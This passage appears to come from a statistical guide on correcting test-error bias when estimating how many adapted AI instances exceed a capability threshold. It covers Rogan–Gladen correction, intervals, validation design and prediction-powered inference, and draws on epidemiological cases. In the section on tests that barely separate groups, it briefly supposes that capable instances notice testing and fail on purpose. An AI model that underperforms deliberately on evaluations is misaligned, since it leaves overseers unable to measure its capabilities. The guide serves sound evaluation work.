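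The correction doesn't help when a capability is too rare. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched about five million Texas police crash reports for mentions of a pregnant person involved in the crash, which occur in roughly one report in a thousand. At that rate, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 5,000 false cases, nearly as many as the real ones. A small error in the estimated specificity could therefore shift the result by as much as the true share, and Rafe and Das consider it invalid to correct the whole collection at once.

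They split the reports into two groups instead. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, about 78% of which involved a pregnancy. A language model classified the reports in this group, where true cases were common, and they applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the result. To find cases the keywords had missed, they ran the model on about 500,000 of the remaining reports. It flagged 45, people read 42 of those, and 14 were genuine, which implies roughly 148 missed cases in the whole collection. The final estimate was 5,467 reports involving a pregnancy.

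An evaluator of adapted instances could do something similar by separating those with, say, network tools or security-related skills from the rest. The evaluator would still need to sample the rest, or the estimate would leave out every capable instance the screen missed. The evaluator would also need to follow up thoroughly. Two-thirds of the flagged reports that people read were false alarms, even though the model had flagged fewer than one in 10,000. A capability test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms, and checking each one would require a reference assessment.

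### Estimates below zero

Suppose only 30 of the 1,000 instances in the running example had tested positive. The corrected share would be (0.03 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = −2.7%. A share can't be negative, so something in the calculation must be wrong.

A small negative estimate can occur by chance. If the specificity is 0.95 and none of 1,000 sampled instances is above the threshold, the test should produce about 50 false positives, and nearly half of all such samples will contain fewer. Forty-five positives would give an estimate of −0.7%. Thirty positives are hard to explain by chance, because so few would occur in less than one sample in 500, even if no instance were above the threshold. The specificity for these instances is probably higher than 0.95. The evaluator might have measured it on instances that were unusually prone to false positives, or someone might since have removed a leaked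 answer from the test.

Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, notes that estimates below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Apart from sampling error, the apparent share must lie between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, which are 5% and 80% in the running example. An apparent share of 85% would give a corrected share of 107%, a sign that the sensitivity is higher than the evaluator thought.

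A common response is to replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, for instance, does so whenever the raw share of similar reviews is below 3.2%, the classifier's false-positive rate. That rule keeps impossible numbers out of a results table, but it also turns a sign of trouble into what looks like a finding. "The corrected share is 0%" reads as reassurance. In the example with 30 positives, it could be badly wrong:

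| Assumed specificity | Corrected share, with 30 positives in 1,000 and a sensitivity of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | −2.7% |
| 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.98 | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 2.5% |
| 1.00 | 3.75% |

The data more or less rule out the top row and leave the others open. If the test almost never gives false positives on these instances, nearly 4% of them are above the threshold, but an evaluator who truncates at zero will report none. Some pairs of sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed share, whatever the true share was. Edwards and colleagues recommend that analysts trying a range of plausible values discard those pairs.

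Truncation also biases averages. When the error rates are known, the estimator is unbiased, as Lee and colleagues note, which means that it gives the true share on average over many samples. This holds only if negative estimates are kept. Suppose an evaluator surveys 1,000 instances every month with the test from the running example, and none is ever above the threshold. The untruncated estimates will average out to zero, but if the evaluator raises every negative estimate to zero, the average will be about 0.4%.

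Some statistical methods cannot return a negative share. Speybroeck and colleagues take a survey with 25 positives among 500 people and a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives about −7%. Their Bayesian model, which starts by treating every true share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives 0.48%. The data still conflict with the assumed specificity, because a specificity of 90% should have produced about 50 false positives and there were only 25 positives of any kind. When they allowed the specificity to lie anywhere from 85% to 95%, the estimate doubled to 0.96% and the upper limit of its interval rose from 1.7% to 3.1%. The second version reflects the uncertainty better, because it can give more weight to specificities that fit the data.

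Negative estimates also occur in AI evaluation. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) measured how often four language models recommended titles missing from the catalogue they were supposed to match. Another language model judged whether each title was in the catalogue. For films, the raw rates of missing titles ranged from 0.6% to 2.7%, and correction made three of the four negative. Ravikumar attributed this to a shortage of labels, since only three of the film titles checked by hand were missing, and kept the raw rates as the main result.

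The study's error figures point to a more direct cause of the three negative estimates. They imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 hand-checked films that were in the catalogue. This single mistake gives a false-positive rate of 2.5% for missing titles, which is higher than three of the four raw rates, so correcting those three makes them negative. The raw rates may still be the better ones to publish here, but the validation data cannot distinguish them from zero.

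### Tests that barely separate the two groups

The estimator divides by J, so it multiplies any error in the apparent share by 1/J. In the running example, an error of one percentage point in the apparent share becomes an error of 1.3 points in the corrected share, and if J were 0.1, it would become an error of 10 points.

In a real case from Fiedler's study, the language model Mistral Large judged whether the reasoning of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, led to the right answer on biology questions, without seeing the final answer. It approved about 75% of the correct responses and about 65% of the incorrect ones, which gives a J of 0.094. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, while the judge's raw estimate was 69.9%. Correcting that estimate with error rates measured on Gemma's own answers gave 57.5%, with an interval from 0 to 100%. The correction made the estimate less accurate, although the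 width of the interval made this obvious. Fiedler also cites work from 2003 showing that a corrected prevalence can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

If J is exactly zero, the formula fails because it divides by zero. Capable and incapable instances then test positive at the same rate, so the apparent share is the same whatever the true share is, and no other method could recover the true share from those results.

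J can be negative. Suppose capable instances notice that they are being tested and nearly always fail on purpose, so that 2% of them test positive, compared with 5% of the incapable ones. J is then −0.03. By Rogan and Gladen's standard this procedure is not a test, but the algebra still holds. In a supplement to their paper, Edwards and colleagues calculated the apparent share for many combinations of sensitivity and specificity and put it back into the estimator, which returned the true share whenever J was not zero. A procedure that is reliably wrong therefore carries information, but with a J of −0.03 the formula would magnify any error in the apparent share about 33 times. A negative J is useful only if it is far from zero and the evaluator has measured it well, and instances that fail on purpose might not do so at a steady rate.

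### No positives at all

An evaluator might test 300 instances and find no positives. If the test never gives a false positive, the corrected share is 0 / Se, which is zero whatever the sensitivity is. The upper bound on the share still depends on the sensitivity.

If 300 instances all test negative on a perfect test, the upper bound on the capable share is about 1% with 95% confidence. At a true share of 1%, the chance of drawing no capable instance in 300 tries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A useful approximation to this bound is 3 divided by the sample size. If the test catches only half of the capable instances, a true share of 2% produces the same 1% chance of a positive on each draw, so the upper bound rises to 2%. In general, the bound is about 3 / (n × Se), where n is the number of instances tested and Se is the test's sensitivity, the share of capable instances it catches. With 300 instances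 and a sensitivity of 0.2, the bound would be 5%.

With the running example's specificity of 0.95, testing 300 instances should produce about 15 false positives, and the chance of seeing no positives at all is about one in five million. If that happens, the formula gives −6.7%, and the evaluator should find out why the test is behaving differently from the way it did in validation.

In *Catching One in Five*, an automated check of a coffee-ordering agent failed none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues found that the Rogan–Gladen formula could not correct this result. When the apparent share is zero, the formula's numerator is Sp − 1, where Sp is the specificity. This is zero or negative, so no specificity gives a positive estimate. They conclude that a reader given a rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

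This is too strong as a general statement. If the check had consistently caught 20% of faulty conversations, 100 passes in a row would have put the upper bound at about 15%. But nobody had shown that it caught any. Its pass-or-fail decision ignored the quality scores, so its sensitivity to most of the defects the reviewers found was effectively zero. J was then also effectively zero, and the passes provided no information about quality. A run of negatives from a capability test is equally uninformative until someone has shown that the test can detect a capable instance.

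Zhang and colleagues also considered a nonzero rate. If a similar check failed 10% of conversations and never failed a good one, a sensitivity between 0.18 and 0.22 would imply that 45% to 56% of conversations were faulty. With a specificity of 0.95, the range would be 29% to 38%. They present these figures only as an illustration, because they never measured the specificity. Their sensitivity is also the share of recurring faults that the check detected, whereas the formula requires the share of faulty conversations that it detected.

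### The correction does not identify the capable instances

In the running example, the correction lowers the estimate from 80 capable instances to 40. It does not identify which instances are capable, because the formula uses only the total number of positives.

The share of positives that are correct is π·Se / p, which here is 40%, or 32 of the 80. A positive result still raises the probability that an instance is above the threshold from 4% to 40%. Edwards and colleagues note that a positive result raises this probability whenever J is greater than zero.

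The other eight capable instances are among the 920 negatives. An evaluator who gave a reference assessment only to the 80 positives would find 32 capable instances and might wrongly conclude that the estimate of 40 was too high. To find the other eight, the evaluator would also have to assess the negatives, fewer than 1% of which are above the threshold.

A test can therefore estimate a share well even if it judges individual cases poorly. Across all three of Ravikumar's catalogues, the judge was wrong about 24 of 201 hand-checked titles. It wrongly rejected 16 and wrongly accepted eight, so the share it placed in the catalogue was only four percentage points too low. Ravikumar chose the judge for this small net error, but warns that it is weak evidence of reliability on a single title. A method can also do well on the usual accuracy scores and still estimate the share badly. A rule that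 declared every title to be in the catalogue had a higher F1 score than two of the matching methods in the comparison, although it would have put the rate of missing titles at zero.

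## How uncertain the corrected share is

In the running example, the correction turns an apparent share of 8% into the true share of 4% because the example supplied the test's true error rates. A real evaluator would have to estimate those rates from a *validation set*, a group of instances that have results from both the test and the reference assessment.

Suppose the validation set contains 200 instances below the threshold, 190 of which test negative, and 50 instances above it, 40 of which test positive. The estimated specificity is still 0.95, the estimated sensitivity 0.80 and the corrected share 4%. But the corrected share now has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, and a reasonable 95% interval runs from 0 to 8.3%.

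### Where the uncertainty comes from

The variance of the corrected share is approximately

Var = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m1 ] / J²

Here n is the number of instances in the survey, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of validation instances below and above the threshold. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues derive the formula with the delta method, which calculates how much a small error in each estimated input would change the result. The formula assumes that the survey and the validation set are independent.

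The three terms in the brackets come from the apparent share, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the running example they are very unequal:

| Estimated input | Its standard error (points) | Shift in the corrected share per point of error | Resulting standard error (points) | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent share (80 of 1,000) | 0.86 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 24.7% |
| Specificity (190 of 200) | 1.54 | 1.28 | 1.97 | 73.5% |
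| Sensitivity (40 of 50) | 5.66 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.7% |

Sensitivity is by far the least well measured of the three, but errors in it hardly change the result because it affects only the capable instances, which are 4% of the population. An error in sensitivity shifts the result by π/J times the error, while an error in specificity, which affects the other 96%, shifts it by (1 − π)/J times the error. When most instances have the capability, an error in sensitivity shifts the result more than an equal error in specificity.

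Surveying more instances barely helps, because most of the variance comes from specificity. Surveying 10,000 instances instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error from 2.3 points to 2.0, and surveying even more would not take it noticeably below that. Adding 200 instances known to be below the threshold to the validation set would lower it to 1.8. A better test, with a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 5%, would lower it to 1.2 with the original sample sizes.

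Even testing the whole population leaves most of the uncertainty. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) derives the variance for a sample from a finite population, treating the number of positives as the sum of two random counts, one from the true cases and one from the rest. If a provider hosts 1,000 instances and the evaluator tests all of them, the standard error falls only from 2.3 points to 2.2. Testing them all removes the sampling error, but the test still misclassifies some instances at random, and the error rates are still estimates.

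The formula also treats the sampled instances as independent, but they may not be. Ten instances from one customer probably share instructions and skills, so the evaluator learns less from them than from ten instances from ten customers. The peer-review study *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had this problem because many of its pairs of reviews concerned the same paper. It used a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on randomly redrawn data. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers with replacement, took all the pairs from those papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity at random around the measured values, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval. An evaluator could redraw customers in the same way.

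### Computing an interval

The method for calculating a 95% confidence interval should produce an interval that contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The usual interval for the raw share is 8% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 6.3% to 9.7%. It excludes the true share of 4% because it accounts only for sampling error, not test error. A larger survey would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 8%.

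Lang and Reiczigel published a better interval in 2014. It uses the variance formula above with small adjustments to the counts, and for the running example the steps are:

1. Add 1.92 positives and 1.92 negatives to the survey (half of 1.96² each). The apparent share becomes 81.92 / 1,003.84, or 8.16%.
2. Add one correct and one incorrect result to each half of the validation set. The specificity becomes 191/202, or 0.946, and the sensitivity 41/52, or 0.788.
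3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the adjusted figures, which gives 3.70%.
4. Shift this by 2 × 1.96² × [π·Se(1 − Se)/m1 − (1 − π)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0], using the adjusted figures and sample sizes. The shift is −0.10 points, so the centre is 3.60%.
5. Calculate the standard error from the adjusted figures, which gives 2.42 points, and go 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The result is −1.1% to 8.3%, and the interval stops at zero.

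The fourth equation in the original paper has (1 + π)² where it should have (1 − π)². Fay notes this misprint in *prevSeSp*, the documentation for a statistical software function that computes the interval.

The interval from 0 to 8.3% contains the true share, but it also contains zero and the raw 8%, so the evaluator has halved the estimate but cannot rule out the original figure. Ten of the 200 known-below instances tested positive (5%), as did 80 of the 1,000 sampled ones (8%). If none of the sampled instances were capable, both groups would have the same expected rate of positives, and chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eight, so zero remains possible.

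The added counts matter most when the validation study contains no errors of one kind. *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis* (Hársfalvi, 2025) uses a survey of a parasite in house finches, in which 51 of 2,971 birds tested positive. In validation, the test had detected 32 of 33 infected birds and cleared all 20 uninfected ones. Because the measured specificity is 1, the specificity term of the unadjusted formula is zero, and the interval is about 1.3% to 2.3%. But a specificity of 98.3% would be enough to explain all 51 positives even if no bird were infected, and a test with that specificity would clear all 20 uninfected birds about 70% of the time. The Lang–Reiczigel interval is 0 to 5.3%. The bootstrap described above has the same weakness as the unadjusted formula, because redrawing from a specificity of 1 always gives 1.

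Hársfalvi proposes another interval, based on profile likelihood. For each candidate true share, a computer finds the sensitivity and specificity that make the observed counts most probable. The interval includes the candidate if that probability isn't too far below the highest probability for any share. For the finches, the interval is 0 to 2.3%.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and updates it with the counts. The result is a *credible interval*, which contains the true share with a stated probability, given the prior and the model. For the finches, the Bayesian interval is 0 to 1.9%. The three methods differ this much because a test on only 20 uninfected birds leaves specificity very uncertain. When Hársfalvi applied the methods to a cattle virus, with a test validated on 179 infected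 and 359 uninfected samples, the results were almost identical, at about 35% to 37%.

### How often the intervals contain the true share

In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020), Flor, Weiß and colleagues checked the competing intervals on simulated surveys, where the true share is known. They drew 1,000 combinations of true share, sensitivity, specificity and sample sizes, and generated 1,000 data sets from each. They dropped 21 data sets in which the test appeared to do no better than chance, leaving 999,979.

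Four older intervals contained the true share far too rarely. Three of them (Clopper–Pearson, Sterne and Blaker) treat the estimated error rates as exact. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's, does allow for estimated rates, and Flor and colleagues attribute its poor performance to its normal approximation. All four were much shorter than the newer intervals, which makes them look more precise than they are. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one each contained the true share in close to 95% of data sets. Flor and colleagues slightly prefer the Bayesian interval because it is a little shorter.

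However, Hársfalvi reran the same 1,000 combinations with 20,000 data sets each and found that coverage of the Bayesian interval fell as low as 88.4% and was below 93% in 7.7% of the combinations. Coverage of the Lang–Reiczigel interval never fell below 92.6% and was under 93% in only 0.1% of the combinations. So the Bayesian interval does well in a typical case but can be noticeably overconfident in particular ones. For an evaluator who has to defend a single published figure, the Lang–Reiczigel interval looks like the safer default.

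Flor and colleagues drew the true share evenly from 0 to 100%, so only about one combination in twenty had a share below 5%. Hársfalvi tested 5,625 combinations with shares from 0.5% to 50%, which is closer to what we would expect for a rare capability. The Lang–Reiczigel interval contained the true share at least 95% of the time in 82% of these combinations, and the profile-likelihood interval did so in 89%. For each interval, this coverage fell below 94% in fewer than 1 in 200 combinations. At shares of 2% or less, the profile-likelihood interval was on average 7.8% shorter than the Lang–Reiczigel interval. The difference was larger for very specific tests, around 20% in some settings with a specificity of 0.99. Calculating the profile-likelihood interval requires a computer search instead of a formula, but Hársfalvi has published the code.

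Lee and colleagues tested the Lang–Reiczigel interval by simulating a language model that grades answers with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. They simulated a survey of 1,000 answers and a validation set of 200, and repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 values of the true share. The raw interval almost never contained the true share, except near 75%, where this grader's false positives and false negatives cancel out. The Lang–Reiczigel interval contained the true share close to 95% of the time at every value.

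Lee and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. They wanted to estimate each model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same comparisons. They put a random 10% of the comparisons in the validation set, estimated the win rate on the other 90% from GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, and compared the result with the human votes. Over 100 random splits, coverage for the six models ranged from 95% to 99%.

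However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. The test was also favourable, because the validation comparisons came from the same pool as the rest. The interval had good coverage here, but it might not if error rates differed between validation and survey.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%. After weighting the sample to match the county by sex, ethnicity and zip code, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. That meant 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases. It implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

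The result depended on a test whose specificity was uncertain by about as much as the quantity it was used to measure. In validation, 399 of 401 samples without antibodies tested negative, and 103 of 122 samples with antibodies tested positive. The two false positives give a rate of 0.5%. A true rate of 1.5% would account for all 50 positives in the survey, and a test with that rate would still give two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time.

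Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the counts in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. Their first model starts with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely for the prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity. It then weights each combination of the three by how probable it would make the observed counts: 50 positives in the survey, 399 correct negatives and 103 correct positives. The shortest interval containing 95% of the probability for the prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%.

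This overturned the published conclusion. Gelman and Carpenter left demographic weighting out of this model, which explains some of the gap between 0–1.8% and 2.5–4.2%. But they note that their interval also differs greatly from the one Bendavid and colleagues reported without weighting. They attribute the error to how the original team handled uncertainty in the specificity, including an incorrect use of the delta method.

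When used correctly, the formula gives about the same answer as the Bayesian model. The corrected prevalence is 1.2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and 72% of the variance comes from specificity, almost the same as in the running example. The Lang–Reiczigel interval is 0 to 2.1%. The exact lower limit matters little. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) refitted the first model in *Building up to a hierarchical model* and got an interval of 0.11% to 1.86%.

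Bendavid and colleagues then issued a revised version with much more validation data, from 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity. Across these studies, the test correctly identified 3,308 of 3,324 known negatives and 130 of 157 known positives. With that many known negatives, the specificity term would be small and the interval much narrower.

But adding the studies together is valid only if the test had the same error rates in all of them, and the counts are inconsistent with that. One study found no false positives in 1,102 samples, while others found 4 in 150 and 2 in 31. The statistician Fithian analysed the same data without Bayesian methods and also found them incompatible with a constant specificity. Once he let it vary, he couldn't reject the hypothesis that nobody in the county had been infected.

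Gelman and Carpenter accounted for the variation with a *hierarchical model*, in which each study, including the Santa Clara survey, has its own sensitivity and specificity drawn from a common distribution. They used the other studies to estimate how much these rates tend to vary, and therefore how far the survey's rates might be from the average.

With a weak prior on that variation, the interval for the prevalence ran from 0 to 16%, even though only 1.5% of the people surveyed tested positive. The interval was so wide because the sensitivity data came from three studies, with rates of 92%, 73% and 71%. Three studies were too few to rule out a very wide distribution, so under the model the survey's own sensitivity could be anywhere from 6.5% to 100%. If the test had detected fewer than one case in ten, a positive rate of 1.5% could mean that 16% of residents had antibodies.

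Nobody thought the test was that bad, so Gelman and Carpenter chose a stronger prior. Under this prior, if a test's typical sensitivity is about 83%, a new study has a two-in-three chance of finding a sensitivity between 78% and 87%. The stronger prior narrowed the interval to between 0.1% and 2.1%. The middle estimate was 1.6% under both priors, so the choice of prior mostly affected the interval's width.

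Gelman and Carpenter argue that every method has to make an assumption about how much studies vary, in response to the objection that analysts can get whatever width they like by choosing the prior. Adding all the studies together is equivalent to a prior that allows no variation between them, which is a much stronger and less visible assumption than theirs.

Gelman and Vehtari measured how much the weak-prior version relied on assumptions by slightly strengthening and weakening each part of the model. The estimated prevalence was about ten times as sensitive to the priors on the test's average error rates as to the survey result.

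Weak priors can bias an estimate as well as widen its interval. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) estimated antibody prevalence in an Australian city with a hierarchical model and found that the estimate fell as they adjusted for more characteristics of the sample.

An evaluator of adapted instances would probably have only one validation study, which can't show how much error rates vary between studies. For example, the 200 known-below instances might all run in one harness. Calculating the interval as if they represented every harness would repeat the assumption in the revised Santa Clara analysis, and adding more instances from the same harness would only make the interval narrower and more misleading.

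### Dividing the validation effort

If an evaluator can afford 250 validation instances, how many should be below the threshold? Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for the ratio that makes the interval shortest:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

In the running example this is 11.5 × 0.5, or about 6 known-below instances for each known-above one. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a different ratio:

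m0 / m1 = [(1 − π)/π] × √[Sp(1 − Sp) / (Se(1 − Se))]

This is 24 × 0.545, or about 13. Most of the discrepancy arises because the rule uses the apparent share of 8% where the exact calculation uses the true share of 4%. Lee and colleagues derived the rule for graders with sensitivity and specificity close to 1, for which the two shares are usually similar, except when a capability is rare and most positives are false.

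Fortunately, the choice between 6 and 13 makes little difference:

| Known below | Known above | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 2.75 |
| 200 | 50 | 2.30 |
| 213 | 37 | 2.26 |
| 232 | 18 | 2.22 |

An equal split is clearly wasteful, but the last three rows are nearly the same. There is also good reason to stop short of the optimum, because with only 18 known-above instances the sensitivity would have a standard error of more than 9 points. That would be a problem if the capability turned out to be common, or if the survey found no positives and the upper bound depended on sensitivity.

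When the error rates aren't yet known, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them for the rule with a pilot of, for instance, ten validation cases of each kind. Ten is very few for a test that rarely gives false positives. If the false-positive rate is 5%, about 60% of such pilots would contain no false positives. Their procedure adds one error to each count to avoid an estimate of zero, so the lowest false-positive rate it can return from ten cases is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. But the values in the table vary little, so a rough split is good enough.

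Evaluators also have to divide tests between the survey and the validation set. Larremore and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 for antibody surveys, when tests were scarce and researchers could use each one either in the field or on samples of known status. They found that in many scenarios, additional tests improved the prevalence estimate most when used for validation. The running example, which uses 1,250 tests in all, would also benefit from more validation. If every test cost the same, the best division would be about 683 in the survey, 527 on known-below instances and 40 on known-above ones. This would reduce the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.9 with the same number of tests.

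For adapted instances, a validation instance probably costs more than a survey test, because someone has to establish its status with a reference assessment. The more that assessment costs, the fewer validation instances are worth buying. The running example's ratio of 200 known-below instances to 1,000 surveyed ones is about right if a validation instance costs 15 times as much as a survey test. If it costs less than that, the evaluator should shift effort toward validation.

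Instances known to be above the threshold are especially hard to find, since an evaluator sampling at random would have to assess about 1,250 instances to find 50 of them. An evaluator with the resources for that many reference assessments would have little need for the less accurate test.

A precise estimate takes many instances, even when the evaluator divides them sensibly among the three samples. To estimate a true share of 4% to within about two percentage points with the test from the running example, an evaluator would need roughly 3,000 surveyed instances, plus 1,500 known to be below the threshold and 50 known to be above it.

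### When the raw share is closer to the truth

Correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can make the estimate worse. The *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth, includes both effects because it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Correction lowers this error only if the squared bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds.

In the running example, the corrected share is clearly more accurate than the raw share. The raw share is 4 points too high on average, and its root mean squared error, a measure of its typical distance from the truth, is 4.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for the corrected share. Estimating the error rates introduces a slight bias in the corrected share, but by Lee and colleagues' formula it is only about 0.02 points here.

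The raw share is more accurate than the corrected share when the true share is near 20%, because this test's false positives and missed cases cancel there. At exactly 20%, the typical error is 1.3 points for the raw share and 2.8 points for the corrected share. With the sample sizes in the example, the raw share is more accurate for any true share between about 11% and 32%. Larger samples narrow this range because they reduce the variance but not the bias of the raw share. With ten times as many instances in both the survey and the validation set, the range is about 17% to 23%.

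An evaluator can't use the raw share only when the true share is in that range, because finding out whether it is requires a correction. The raw interval is also too narrow even when the bias is zero, because it ignores the uncertainty in the error rates.

For a rare capability, the corrected share is more accurate than the raw share only if the validation set is large enough. At a true share of 4%, the corrected share has the smaller mean squared error only if the validation set includes at least about 50 instances known to be below the threshold. With 20 such instances, its standard error would be more than 6 percentage points, while the raw share's typical error is 4.1 points.

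## Alternatives that use thorough assessments of randomly chosen instances

A reference assessment shows whether an instance is above the threshold and whether the capability test classified it correctly. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses these assessments only to estimate the test's error rates. But if the evaluator chose the assessed instances at random, the share of them above the threshold is also an estimate of the true share. For a rare capability, this estimate is often better than the corrected one.

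With 250 reference assessments and a very large number of tested instances, the corrected share in the running example has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. Ignoring the test and counting the capable instances among 250 randomly chosen ones gives a standard error of 1.2 points. A method that combines the test results with these random assessments gives 1.0 points.

### Other estimates from the same assessments

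Suppose the evaluator assesses 250 random instances and finds 9 above the threshold, 7 of which test positive. Of the 241 below the threshold, 9 test positive. So 3.6% of the assessed instances are above the threshold and 6.4% test positive. The evaluator also gives the test to many thousands of other instances, of which 8% test positive. As before, the true share above the threshold is 4%.

*Direct estimation* uses D, the share of assessed instances above the threshold, as the estimate and does not use the test. D is 3.6%. The standard error is √[π(1 − π)/m], where m is the number of assessments. The method assumes only that the assessed instances have the same true share as the population.

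*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, starts with the raw share from the large survey and subtracts the test's average error among the assessed instances:

PPI = p − (a − D)

Here a is the share of assessed instances that test positive. In this group, the test overstated the share above the threshold by 6.4 − 3.6 = 2.8 percentage points, so the estimate for the population is 8 − 2.8 = 5.2%. The method assumes that the net error, false positives minus missed cases, is the same in the population as in the assessed group.

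In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the method for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. For an average, the formula is the same as the difference estimator from survey sampling. When the predictions are good, the method can greatly reduce the number of reliable measurements needed. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, the team needed 189 human-labelled images when it also used a computer's classifications, and 449 without them.

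When the predictions are poor, PPI can be less precise than direct estimation. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight, λ:

PPI++ = D + λ(p − a)

Setting λ to 0 gives direct estimation, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The value with the lowest variance is

λ = Cov(reference verdict, test result) / [(1 + m/n) × Var(test result)]

where n is the number of instances that have only a test result. A test unrelated to the truth gets a λ near zero, and the method then ignores it. In this sample λ is about 0.43, so the estimate is 3.6 + 0.43 × 1.6 = 4.3%. Like direct estimation and PPI, it requires the assessed instances to be a random sample of the population.

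*Conditional calibration* asks what share of positives are really above the threshold, and what share of negatives are. If these shares are A and B, the estimate is

p·A + (1 − p)·B

Here A is 7/16 and B is 2/234, which again gives 4.3%. The method assumes that A and B are the same in the population. It gives the same estimate as PPI++ because the two formulas are algebraically the same when the test has only two results and the survey is very large.

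The Rogan–Gladen estimator, with a sensitivity of 7/9 and a specificity of 232/241 from the same sample, gives 5.8%. One sample isn't enough to tell which method is best. When the methods all use the same assessments, each produces a weighted average of the direct and Rogan–Gladen estimates. PPI gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate a weight of J, which is 0.74 in this sample. PPI++ gives it a weight of λ × J, or 0.32, because PPI++ accounts for how noisy that estimate is.

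### When the validation set has a different true share

Lee and colleagues compared five estimators by what each assumes is the same in the validation set and the population. The differences between the estimators are large for the validation set of 200 instances below the threshold and 50 above it, where the test gave 10 false positives and missed 10 cases. The evaluator collected those instances to measure error rates, so 20% of them are above the threshold, compared with 4% of the population.

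| Method | What it assumes | Estimate with this validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | The test's errors cancel out in the population | 8% |
| Direct estimation | Same true share | 20% |
| PPI | Same net error | 8% |
| Conditional calibration | Same share above the threshold among positives, and among negatives | 11% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Same sensitivity and specificity | 4% |

PPI leaves the raw share unchanged because the 10 false positives and 10 missed cases cancel. PPI++ and conditional calibration both give 11%, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate is right.

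Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true share at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the validation data, without changing the judge's error rates. Only the Rogan–Gladen form stayed unbiased throughout. That result depends on the error rates being the same in both sets, and a different mix of instances could easily make them differ.

The original PPI paper uses the same solution. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted plankton in underwater images from 2014 using human labels from 2013, so they had to allow for a change in how common plankton was. They dropped the net-error formula and instead inverted the table of error rates, which is the Rogan–Gladen correction when there are two categories. Their interval contained the true count, unlike the interval from the uncorrected classifications.

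Even a random validation set goes out of date if instances keep learning. Suppose the true share rises from 4% to 8%, the test's error rates stay the same, and the evaluator combines last year's 250 random assessments with a new survey. On average, direct estimation still gives 4% because it uses no new data, PPI++ and conditional calibration give 5.2%, PPI gives 7%, and Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 8%. Each method's estimate reflects a fraction of the change equal to its weight on the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

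A method that picks up only part of the change may still have the smaller typical error if the change is small. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) calculates how large the change must be before the Rogan–Gladen form has a lower mean squared error than conditional calibration. For the running example, with 250 old random assessments and a very large new survey, this happens once the true share has risen by about 2.4 percentage points.

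### Precision when the assessed instances are a random sample

If the assessments are recent and the instances were a random draw, the Rogan–Gladen estimator's robustness has no benefit, and its extra variance is a pure cost. These are the standard errors for the running example with 250 reference assessments:

| Method | Very many instances tested | 1,000 instances tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen (200 below, 50 above) | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
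| PPI | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Direct estimation | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| PPI++ | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |

The top row favors the correction, because finding its 50 capable instances would take about 1,250 random assessments. Estimating the share directly from those 1,250 assessments would give a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points. A random sample of 250 would contain about 10 capable instances, and the Rogan–Gladen standard error would then be 1.9 points.

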